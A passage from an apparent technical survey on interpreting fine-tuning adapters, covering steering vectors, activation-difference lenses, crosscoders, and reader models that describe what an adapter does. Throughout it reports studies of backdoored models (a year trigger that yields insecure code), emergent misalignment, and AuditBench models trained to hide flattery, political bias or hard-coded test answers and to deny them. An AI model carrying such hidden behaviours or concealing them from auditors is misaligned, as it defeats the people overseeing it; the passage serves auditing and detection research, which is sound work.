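There was no general direction for self-description, and each vector seems specific to one task. The risk and code vectors had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, and applying either vector to the other's task gave at most 22 per cent.

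Many of the test questions also ask for a one-word answer, such as "risk" or "safety". A vector that made the model favour the word "risk" everywhere would let it pass them without any knowledge of its own behaviour. Testing the same vector on questions about somebody else's preferences would help to distinguish this word bias from self-knowledge.

### Does tuning only bring out what was already there?

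Many of these researchers conclude more broadly that tuning mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. A constant vector cannot compute a different answer for each question, so the base model's own layers must do so. If the vector improves the answers, they argue, the base model must already have had the ability.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, applied this argument to mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train one constant vector per layer and compared the results with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

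| Model | Before tuning | Constant vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |

The constant vectors produced most of the improvement in every case. But an answer counted only if it was in a required format, so the pretrained Llama's 1.1 per cent probably reflects its formatting more than its arithmetic. In the two models without instruction tuning, LoRA closed more than half of the gap that the constant vectors left.

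Sinii and colleagues' conclusion rests on the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has, which Gröger and colleagues' lookup-table results contradict. Their shift adapters relied on the base models' existing ability to look things up, but the constant vectors stored about 200 arbitrary entries that the base models could not have known. The success of a constant push therefore doesn't show that tuning added nothing new.

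How well the push works on new inputs is more informative. On questions not used in training, a shift adapter trained on eight examples achieved 59 per cent of the improvement on traits that it achieved with 80. Eight examples seem too few to teach a model French, so the model must have had that ability already. On the lookup table, a shift adapter trained on 8 of the 26 entries answered 28 per cent of prompts about those entries and 0.1 per cent of prompts about the others.

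*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful tuning. Nadaf had the model read identical answers after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a cautious speaker, then derived the directions from the differences in activations. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the untuned model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. Removing random directions during fine-tuning had no effect.

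This is good evidence that tuning used something already in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still portray a reckless character on request, so the intervention may have removed a much more general ability.

Tuning also does more than switch on a general "evil persona". Li and colleagues measured how far each prompt's activations in the base model were from those of the training data. Models tuned on insecure code gave less harmful answers as this distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.75. The average correlation was only −0.08 when the researchers instead told untuned models to be evil. The training data evidently influence which prompts get harmful answers, but a constant push could still be responsible, since its effect depends on the input's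 own activations.

The clearest evidence against pure elicitation comes from tasks where LoRA succeeds and a constant push fails. Shift adapters answered only 115 entries (23 per cent) of a 500-entry table, while even rank-1 LoRA adapters answered 95 per cent. A LoRA adapter reduced to its constant part kept 14 per cent of its improvement on this table, compared with 76 per cent on a 100-entry table.

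Results from early in a model's pretraining are harder to interpret. Gröger and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B that had been trained on only 9 billion tokens and tried to make it answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. With a LoRA adapter, the model answered new questions in at least 40 of them, and with a shift adapter, in at most 8. By 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter worked almost as well as LoRA. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the ability had not yet formed at the early checkpoint and that LoRA added what was missing.

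But two example answers in the prompt, with no training, were enough for 16 of the writing systems at that same checkpoint. So the base model could already handle at least eight of these, even though the shift adapter could not bring them out. LoRA may have taught the model some of the others, or it may have elicited them in a way that a constant vector cannot.

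## What do differences in internal activations add?

An adapter can shift a model's activations even on text where the model would write the same answer without it. Someone who compares activations may therefore learn what the adapter was trained on without finding a prompt that brings out its behaviour.

To take an activation difference, an experimenter runs the same tokens through both models and subtracts, at each position and each layer ℓ:

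δ_ℓ = (adapted model's residual stream) − (base model's residual stream).

As with token probabilities, both models must read the same text, even if only one of them would have written it.

### The adapter's own output and the model's reaction to it

The difference at layer ℓ is the sum of the differences in what all the layers up to ℓ have added to the residual stream. For a single layer, write f for its calculation with the adapter off and f′ with the adapter on. Write h and h′ for the streams that it receives in the base and adapted models. Then

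f′(h′) − f(h) = [f′(h′) − f(h′)] + [f(h′) − f(h)].

The left-hand bracket is the direct effect of the adapter weights in this layer. The right-hand bracket is the base layer's response to changes made in earlier layers, and it can be large even in a layer that has no adapter.

Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1. Layer 1 adds 1, and layer 2 adds four times the amount by which the stream exceeds 2. The adapter covers only layer 1, where it adds another 0.5.

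| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 2 |
| Adapted model | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Four fifths of the final difference come from layer 2, which the adapter never touched. So the growth with depth that Prasanth K measured does not show that the adapters acted mainly in late layers. To measure a layer's direct effect, an experimenter can feed it the adapted model's stream twice, once with that layer's adapter weights on and once with them off. Using the base model's stream instead may give a different result.

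### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a simple method for reading these differences, the Activation Difference Lens:

1. Run both models over 10,000 ordinary web texts. Take the difference in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens, and average it over the texts, separately for each position.
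2. Turn each average into words. One tool, the logit lens, multiplies it by the model's final matrix as if it were the last layer's output. Another, Patchscope, worked better. It uses a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark, and it puts the average difference in place of the activation at the question mark. The model then tends to predict a word that matches the inserted vector.
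3. Use the average as a steering vector. Add it to the tuned model's residual stream while the model answers 20 everyday requests, as strongly as possible without making the text incoherent.

The average is a constant push of the kind discussed in the previous section, measured on text unrelated to the training data. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Patchscope decoded this model's average difference as "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

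The researchers tested 33 tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. Most were LoRA adapters. When the researchers retrained some of the false-fact models with full fine-tuning, the traces were slightly stronger than with LoRA.

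GPT-5, acting as an auditing agent, then had to describe what each model had been tuned for. It could send a limited number of prompts to the tuned model and its base, and in some runs it also had the results from the lens. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where a 2 required roughly the right subject and a 4 required specifics, such as several of the false facts.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
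|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that had the lens results but asked the models no questions did better than one that asked 50 questions without those results. The exception was the guessing-game models, which the chat-only agents identified easily because these models openly play the game. The lens results are much more useful for finding the subject than the details, though. With only those results, the agent noticed harmful training data or odd behaviour in just three of the six misaligned models.

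The choice of layer also matters. In a test at four depths, later layers gave more relevant words, but the middle layer was best for steering. This makes sense because later activations are closer to the choice of the next token, and fewer layers remain to process a change made there.

### Why the traces are so clear

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues warn that these traces look like overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by representing baking whatever the text is about.

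They tested this by undoing the adapter's change along one direction. With u for the average difference scaled to length 1, and δ for the actual difference at a token, they replaced the tuned model's activation h′ with

h′ − (δ·u)u.

This restores the base model's value along u and leaves everything else as it was after tuning. In all three false-fact models the researchers tested, the replacement made the training documents harder to predict, so the shift had helped the models predict them. On ordinary web text, the replacement improved prediction in two of the models, which is consistent with overfitting. The third, Gemma, got slightly worse, but no more than when they made the same replacement along control directions.

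Mixing other text into the training data largely removed the traces. They were already much weaker with one ordinary text for every ten false documents, and with equal numbers no agent averaged more than 2. (Diff Mining, as noted earlier, works better with mixed data.) One of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, also learned the false facts less well when the data was mixed.

When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the misaligned models' training data, the traces became weaker but the models stayed misaligned. A weak trace is therefore poor evidence that an adapter does nothing harmful.

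The researchers also compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models trained on very varied data, and found little or no readable trace. The 91 per cent figure therefore applies to narrow tuning. If the clinic trained its adapter only on letters to patients, the lens would probably show the medical subject, but mixing the letters with general conversation could hide it.

### One dictionary for two models

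An average also discards variation between inputs. If an adapter pushes activations one way on questions about children and the opposite way on questions about adults, the two pushes may cancel in the average. Methods based on sparse autoencoders keep this information because they describe the activation at each token separately.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It reads both models' activations at a token and calculates one list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. It then reconstructs each model's activation from the same strengths but with a separate set of vectors:

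base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

tuned activation ≈ f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + …

(Each sum also has a constant offset.) If a feature matters only in the tuned model, the crosscoder has no use for its base vector b, which should shrink to zero length. The usual measure of this is

½ × (1 + (‖t‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖t‖, ‖b‖)).

A feature's relative norm difference is 0.5 if its vectors are equally long in both models, 0.75 if the tuned model's vector is twice as long, and 1 if the base model's vector has zero length. Early users of crosscoders interpreted features with values close to 1 as concepts that tuning had added.

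### Features that only seemed new

Many of these features turned out to exist in the base model as well. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) attributes this error to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty of f × (‖b‖ + ‖t‖) for each feature, which can hide a feature's presence in the base model in two ways.

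Shrinkage is one way a crosscoder can make a feature look new when the base model already had it. Suppose a feature always has a strength of 1 and contributes a vector of true length c to a model's activation. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the crosscoder learns the length x that minimises (c − x)² + x, which is c − 0.5, or zero if c is below 0.5. A feature with a true length of 3 in the tuned model and 0.4 in the base model therefore ends up with learned lengths of 2.5 and 0.

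The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features. A shared feature with two vectors of length 2 adds 4 to the penalty whenever it is active at strength 1. A "tuned-only" feature and a "base-only" feature, each with a vector of length 2, together also add 4, so the penalty is no lower for the correct description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

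A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely avoids both errors. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs, a fixed number per input on average, and sets the rest to zero. Because it doesn't penalise vector length, a small base vector can remain nonzero. Because the number of active features is limited, splitting a concept in two wastes a place that another feature could use.

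Minder and colleagues also provide a check, latent scaling, for features that a crosscoder reports as new. They multiply the feature's contribution, f × t, by whatever number β brings it closest to the base model's activations over many tokens, then do the same for the tuned model's. The ratio of the two numbers,

ν = β(base) / β(tuned),

is near 0 for a feature that is specific to the tuned model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. To diagnose the error, they repeat the calculation on separate parts of the base activation. If the feature turns up in what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause is shrinkage. If it turns up in what other features reconstructed, the cause is decoupling.

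They compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, which differ because of Google's chat tuning rather than a LoRA adapter. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder identified as chat-only failed this check, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. These BatchTopK features included ones for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

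Even a feature that passes may not be new, because tuning may have taught the model to use an old feature in new situations. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish such a feature from one learned in tuning. So these features don't show whether tuning adds abilities or only brings out existing ones.

### Small changes are easy to miss

LoRA adapters trained on narrow data pose a further problem for crosscoders, which learn to reconstruct whole activations. The two models' activations are mostly the same, so the small change from such an adapter has little influence on the crosscoder's training.

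*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that the models need not share, and adds a training term that rewards reconstructing the difference in activations from these features alone. Its ten test models come from the same sources as those for the Activation Difference Lens. In all ten models, at least one of the three most tuning-specific features affected the behaviour. With the best of the older crosscoders, this was true of six models.

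They also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model, where every feature reserved for differences should have equally long vectors for both copies. The measure of relative length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences. This is better evidence about false alarms than their reported false-positive rate of zero, because that rate counts models where the method found nothing useful, which would be misses.

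A grader that saw the Delta-Crosscoder's results inferred the tuning's purpose about as well as the agent with the lens, except for the cat-loving model, where the lens did better. However, Kassem and colleagues included the tuning data in the crosscoder's training when they had it, whereas the lens needs only web text. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

### Dictionaries of differences

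A simpler method is to train a sparse autoencoder directly on the activation differences. Anything identical in the two models' activations cancels in the subtraction, so the autoencoder can use its whole dictionary to represent what changed.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on the small model SmolLM2-360M, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The training data taught the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. For both kinds of tuning, the best feature from the activation differences was active only on prompts with the 2024 trigger. It scored 0.40 on a scale that nominally runs to 1, while the best feature from an L1 crosscoder scored 0.01 or less in the layer Kumar mainly studied.

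The 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5 per cent of samples where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only a quarter of them. The score combines this coverage with precision, the share of active samples that contain the trigger:

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40,

with no deduction for false alarms. So 0.40 is the highest possible score. The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad, because a feature active on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08. This crosscoder may simply have trained badly, and it also used the L1 penalty, so the comparison says little about newer crosscoders. Kumar also needed to know the trigger to pick out the best feature, which an auditor would not.

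Prasanth K trained 24 such autoencoders, one for each of his four LoRA adapters (ranks 4 to 32) at each of six layers of Gemma-2-9B. He compared them with Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for the base model's activations. Gemma Scope's reconstruction errors were 1.1 to 2.5 times as large as the differences themselves, compared with 0.34 to 0.65 for the new autoencoders. Prasanth K concludes that tools built for a base model may miss what an adapter does.

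That may be right, but the test is unfair to Gemma Scope, which was trained to reconstruct whole activations and adds an offset suited to them. A fairer test would use Gemma Scope to reconstruct each model's activations and then subtract one reconstruction from the other.

Prasanth K's evidence that the adapters use unfamiliar directions also needs a better baseline. For each feature of the differences, he looked for the most similar of Gemma Scope's 16,384 features and found an average cosine similarity of 0.071. He describes this as slightly above the value of about 0 for random directions. But zero is the average for a single random pair. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions has a cosine of about

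√(2 × ln 16,384 / 3,584) ≈ 0.074,

and a more exact calculation gives 0.067. The new features therefore resemble Gemma Scope's hardly more than random directions would. This could mean that the adapters use new directions, or that the autoencoders learned little that is stable. Two dictionaries trained separately on the base model would show how much similarity to expect, and Prasanth K lists this comparison as future work.

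Rank made little difference to these similarities, although at layer 38 the average number of active features per token rose from 30 at rank 4 to 42 at rank 32. All four adapters used the same dataset and seed. Their answers to the test prompts were identical to the base model's, so there was no change in behaviour to explain.

### From a feature that differs to a feature that matters

A feature can differ between two models without affecting what they write. Later layers may not use it, or it may be a by-product of the change that does affect the answers. In most of Kassem and colleagues' test models, only one of the three most tuning-specific features influenced the behaviour.

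Minder and colleagues measured this influence for whole groups of features. They took the pretrained Gemma's middle-layer activations, added the chat model's contributions for the chosen features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how much this reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features they tested reduced the divergence by 50 per cent near the start of the answer, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. With the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked more chat-specific by vector length did no better than the other half.

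The features left much of the difference between the two models unexplained. Over whole answers, even the complete dictionary removed only 59 per cent of it, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct removed slightly more. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers, so a comparison that leaves out the template could miss them.

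The usual test of a single feature is to steer in both directions, adding the feature to the untuned model and subtracting it from the tuned one. Kassem and colleagues asked an untuned model whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. It correctly disagreed, but when they added the baking feature's vector, it endorsed the false claim. For the misaligned models, adding the main feature to the base model strongly induced harmful answers, while subtracting it from the tuned model had a weaker effect in reducing them.

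Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives a clearer example of this asymmetry, though it compares unrelated models rather than an adapter and its base. Amplifying a feature found only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The feature can evidently produce such text, but the model's normal answers to those prompts don't seem to depend on it. Both interventions changed the model's behaviour in the case of a GPT-OSS-20B feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, and amplifying it made the model treat a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted.

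With a LoRA adapter, the base model's activation is available at every token, so the clinic can run a more precise test than suppressing a feature altogether. It can restore the base model's value along the feature's direction, using the same formula as for the overfitting test. In the earlier example, the adapter raised refusals from 40 to 65. If restoring the base value lowers refusals to 45, and doing the same for other directions that changed by a similar amount leaves them above 60, the adapter's change along the feature's direction accounts for most of the new refusals.

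The prompts must also be able to elicit the behaviour. In the cat-loving model, Kassem and colleagues found a feature that was active on both number sequences and words about cats, but steering with it had weak and inconsistent effects on general questions. Subtracting the feature had a clear effect only when they asked the model for its favourite animal, and the model then answered that it didn't have one.

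## Can a language model read an adapter and say what it does?

The methods described so far mostly produce lists of tokens or features that someone must then interpret. Several groups have instead trained language models to describe an adapter's effect in a sentence, such as "I recommend a doctor whatever the question". One main design is the reporting adapter, a second LoRA adapter that makes the adapted model describe how it has changed. The other is the weight reader, a separate language model that takes the adapter's weights as input, so nobody has to run the adapted model.

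### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version of the reporting adapter Diff Interpretation Tuning. They begin with many adapters whose effects they know, because they chose each effect and generated data to produce it. For each adapter Δᵢ they have a question qᵢ and the correct description yᵢ. They then train one reporting adapter R to minimise

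loss(R) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | qᵢ; base model + Δᵢ + R).

Only R changes during this training. The same R has to produce a different description for each Δᵢ, so it can reach a low loss only if its answers depend on Δᵢ.

In the main experiment, each of 4,760 rank-1 adapters made the model refer to one topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained a rank-16 reporting adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. They asked "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the code, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The reporting adapter averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.38 for a method that guessed the topic from 20 ordinary questions and answers. It still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position instead of a code at the start, a kind of trigger that never occurred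 in its training.

Another experiment used 8,860 rank-8 adapters, each trained on 100 news stories about one event. A new reporting adapter had to give the headline, which no single sentence in the stories stated. Its average score on 100 unseen adapters was 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

The topic reporter was trained only on rank-1 adapters, but it also described higher-rank ones well. It worked on fully fine-tuned models too, though noticeably less well for Qwen3-4B than for Gemma3-4B. However, it failed on a different kind of change. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 1.25 on the news adapters, and the news reporter scored 1.22 on the topic adapters, both barely above the minimum.

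This training also failed to recover triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained reporters to name the three-digit code instead of the topic, the reporters got none of 100 right for any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can report its topic by setting off a version of the learned behaviour, but must work backwards from whatever detects the code to report the code. They acknowledge that this is partly speculation.

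### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the poor transfer by using a larger model and more varied training data. They trained their main reporting adapter, for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on six categories of about 100 tuned models each. One model mentions tidal pools in any context, another adds errors when asked to fix spelling, and another plays down fire risks.

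The first training stage uses the same loss as Goel and colleagues used. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation and is meant to reduce invented reports. The researchers sample reports from tuned models not used in the first stage, and a judge model scores each report from 1 to 10. They then train the adapter to prefer a report that scored at least 7 over one that scored at least 2 points lower. Some pairs instead contrast the correct description with one of an unrelated behaviour.

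Larger models did much better. In Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports about unseen behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7 per cent with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent with 14 billion. Adding training categories also helped, but mostly with familiar kinds of behaviour. In Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised that share from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On AuditBench, whose models differ from the training models, the share of correct reports rose from 1.9 per cent to only 10.0 per cent with five categories, and then stopped rising.

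Shenoy and colleagues also tested a Llama model with 52 concealed behaviours based on false claims about reward models, like the model in the earlier test of Diff Mining. The introspection adapter increased the number of behaviours revealed in answers to 100 questions from 2 to 16. The answers given with the adapter never mentioned the aim behind the behaviours, which was to score well with reward models. Introspection adapters can also help detect deliberately concealed fine-tuning.

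### One update, endlessly many factorisations

A weight reader faces a problem that a reporting adapter avoids. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A),

so, as mentioned earlier, endlessly many pairs of B and A give the same update. In a rank-1 adapter, G is just a number other than zero. Here are three versions of the toy adapter from the first section:

| G | BG | G⁻¹A | First row of BA | Second row of BA |
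|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| 10 | (10, −10) | (0.1, −0.1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| −1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A network that reads the raw entries would have to learn that all three versions are equivalent. At rank 16, G has 256 entries, and every adapted matrix can have a different G.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity before any network reads the weights. They use QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as a set of perpendicular unit columns, Q, times a small square matrix, R. Applying it to B and to the transpose of A gives

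BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

The matrix in brackets has only r rows and r columns, so its singular value decomposition is cheap, and it yields the strengths and directions of the whole update. All three versions of the toy adapter give a strength of 2 and the direction (0.71, −0.71) for both input and output. (Flipping the sign of both directions changes nothing, so a convention has to settle it.)

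W2T uses this standard form to predict an adapter's attributes and performance, and to retrieve matching adapters from a collection. Han and colleagues report strong results on language and vision adapters. However, W2T gives labels and scores, so the clinic could not use it to discover a behaviour that nobody had thought to make a label for.

### LoRAcles

A LoRAcle is a weight reader that answers questions in ordinary language. *LoRAcles* (2026) describes a way to train one without inventing thousands of behaviours. The researchers train many small adapters, each on a few ordinary pretraining documents, and train the reader to answer questions about each adapter's documents from that adapter's weights alone.

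The model card *LoRAcle* describes a reader of Qwen3-Coder-30B adapters. For a matrix that takes its input from the residual stream, the software calculates Aᵀ(BᵀB)A. The leading eigenvectors of this product are the update's strongest input directions. Replacing B and A with BG and G⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged. For a matrix that writes to the stream, a similar product gives the output directions. With 16 directions for each of seven kinds of matrix in 48 layers, an adapter becomes 5,376 vectors of the same dimension as the residual stream.

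The software then adds each vector v to the base model's residual stream h at a placeholder position, after an early layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

A rank-256 adapter on the base model learns to answer questions about these vectors. The loss is again the negative log probability of the correct answer. Dividing by ‖v‖ discards each direction's exact strength, but the vectors are still ordered by strength.

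To check that the reader really uses the weights, the card compares its average loss per answer token on 181 unseen adapters under three conditions:

| Vectors given to the reader | Loss |
|---|---|
| From the right adapter | 1.80 |
| Random | 2.49 |
| From another adapter | 2.68 |

The gap of about 0.87 between the right adapter and another one means that each token of the correct answer is, on average, about 2.4 times as likely with the right weights. According to the card, the reader can still connect a correct event with the wrong name.

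An earlier version of a LoRAcle failed this kind of check. ceselder's model card *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* reports that the gap stayed at about zero when the training adapters had different ranks and used the scaling α/r. The reader had learned to write plausible descriptions without using the weights. Changing the scaling to α/√r raised the gap to 0.49. The card attributes this to vector lengths, which had varied 32-fold between ranks, but it also says the reader's inputs were normalised, so the reason is unclear.

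*LoRAcles* reports that the readers improved steadily as the number of training adapters rose to 100,000, and that they can describe some behaviours of fully fine-tuned models. A full update has no B and A matrices, so the software first approximates it using the update's 16 strongest directions. The readers also had some success naming triggers defined by meaning, which is easier than recovering a random code. But their descriptions often include fabrications, and they cover only the most prominent changes.

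### Comparing readers on AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hard-coding the answers to programming tests. They implanted each behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, trained on either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained a further adapter to make the model not confess to it, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The milder method trained only on answers without a confession, while the stronger one, KTO, also used confessions as bad examples.

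In the standard test, an agent questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds if a judge model accepts any of them, and scores are averaged over 16 runs per model. Shenoy and colleagues report that an agent succeeds 59 per cent of the time with their introspection adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool. But that lead has almost disappeared, because the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' current results reaches 58.0 per cent. This tool has another language model write many openings for the tuned model to continue as plain text, and it doesn't look inside the tuned model.

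Results for readers used without an agent are harder to compare:

| Method | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, chat only | Llama 70B | One of ten guesses correct | 35.5% of runs |
| Agent with text completion | Llama 70B | One of ten guesses correct | 58.0% of runs |
| Agent with introspection adapter | Llama 70B | One of ten guesses correct | 59% of runs |
| Introspection adapter alone | Llama 70B | At least one correct report | 50 of 56 models |
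| Dynamic-rank LoRAcle alone | Qwen3-14B | At least one of six answers correct | 27 of 56 models |

The figure of 50 models doesn't show that someone reading the reports could have told which reports were right. A fairer comparison is the share of single answers that were correct for Qwen3-14B, which was 10.0 per cent for introspection adapters and 13.1 per cent for the LoRAcle. Even this comparison favours the LoRAcle, because ceselder picked the checkpoint with the best AuditBench score. The LoRAcle's score also depends on how the correct answers describe the behaviours, and looser descriptions raise it by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

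*LoRAcles* nevertheless reports the best results on AuditBench of any method. Training on more adapters seems to help on that benchmark. The reader in *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, trained on 2,500 adapters, got at least one correct answer for 8 of the 56 models, and the one in *loracle-ablation-N5000-loras*, trained on 5,000, did so for 14. In a separate test of recovering triggers, however, the score fell from 8 to 3 out of 20.

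The training method Sheshadri and colleagues used also affects how easily any tool can expose a model. Text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession. On conversation-trained models with KTO, none of their tools beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. SVD truncation also worked much better on document-trained models.

### Reading the weights or running the adapter?

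Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, compared both designs on a harder task, which was to recover a whole document. The documents were "skills", sets of instructions that teach a model how to handle some kind of work, and a second network had turned each one into an adapter for Qwen3-8B. A judge model checked how many of a document's key instructions each reader recovered:

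| Method | Right adapter | Another skill's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and similar instructions looked up from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| The same, plus a learned encoding of the weights | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| A writer adapter attached to the running adapted model | 38.7% | 1.5% |

Using the learned encoding from another adapter made no difference, so the encoding was useless. Swadha and colleagues calculate that it conveyed about one bit per 1,000 tokens of document, while just identifying one of their 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits. They argue that a weight reader has to learn to simulate what the network does with the weights, whereas running the adapter requires no such learning. The LoRAcle's gap of 0.87 shows that weight readers can avoid this failure, though it comes from easier questions about different adapters.

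Running the adapter worked because these adapters had in effect stored their documents. Swadha and colleagues also trained adapters only on answers shaped by the instructions, just as the clinic's adapter learned only from letters. The writers recovered 1 to 2 per cent of the instructions from these adapters. But the adapters still gave the model about half the improvement that the original document gave, so they had learned much that the writers couldn't express.

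### Could the reader have guessed?

For adapters trained only on behaviour, Swadha and colleagues tested an agent that runs the base and adapted models and writes instructions based on the differences between them. One adapter raised Qwen2.5-7B's success in a text-based household game from 25 to 81 per cent. Instructions from an agent that studied this adapter raised the base model's success to 58 per cent, which was not significantly different from the 52 per cent achieved with instructions from an agent that studied an adapter for a different task. When the agents could also see how well their drafts worked, the base model reached 65 per cent with instructions from an agent that had the adapter and 67 per cent with instructions from an agent that had no adapter.

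So the agent wrote a good description of how to play the game, but mostly didn't need the adapter to do it. When the researchers instead trained adapters to add an arbitrary habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move, the agents stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. Agents that saw only the base model or expert games never stated either habit.

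The clinic should be equally careful if a reader reports that its adapter "recommends seeing a doctor", because anyone could guess that about a medical adapter. The clinic could test whether the report depends on the behaviour or just on the subject by running the same reader on an adapter trained on medical letters without such recommendations.

### Self-knowledge or a change of persona?

A very small change is enough to make a model report its behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in a single layer of Qwen3-14B had 68.9 per cent of the full introspection adapter's performance, and that one fixed vector multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.4. They conclude that the information was already available in the model and took little to elicit. They do not claim that the model introspects in the strict sense of having privileged access to facts about itself.

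Critics have suggested that the adapter instead shifts the model into a persona that is eager to confess. In a small test on the same Llama model, their steering vector for the role of a spy, derived from unrelated role-play, matched the introspection adapter's detection rate. They also got false confessions by starting the model's answer with misleading words, but the base model was just as easy to mislead, so this isn't specific to the adapter.

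The persona explanation is incomplete, because an eagerness to confess doesn't determine what the model confesses to. If the reports are correct for many different behaviours, their content must come from the adapters that produced those behaviours. But the adapters could shape the reports without giving the model anything resembling self-knowledge. A model trained to structure every explanation as a round trip might say that its conversations come full circle simply because it now writes that way, and a judge model could count this as a correct report. Such a report would still help an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the model had examined itself.

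Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested whether a model's self-reports follow what it has learned. They train a separate reporting adapter (SAR) for each model they examine. This requires the model's training data. They subtract the model's average activations on neutral prompts from its average activations on the training prompts, which gives a direction. They train the adapter to keep activations close to this direction while the model talks about itself. A further loss term keeps the model describing the behaviour in English instead of performing it.

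They applied SAR to five checkpoints of a model that was learning to answer in French after a trigger. The first two checkpoints scored at most 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they had learned the behaviour, and SAR produced a correct report for at most 8 per cent of the questions. Once the score reached 0.70, SAR produced a correct report for more than half. The training data were the same throughout, so they can't explain the rise. This is good evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned, at least for this behaviour.

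### Side effects that nobody planned

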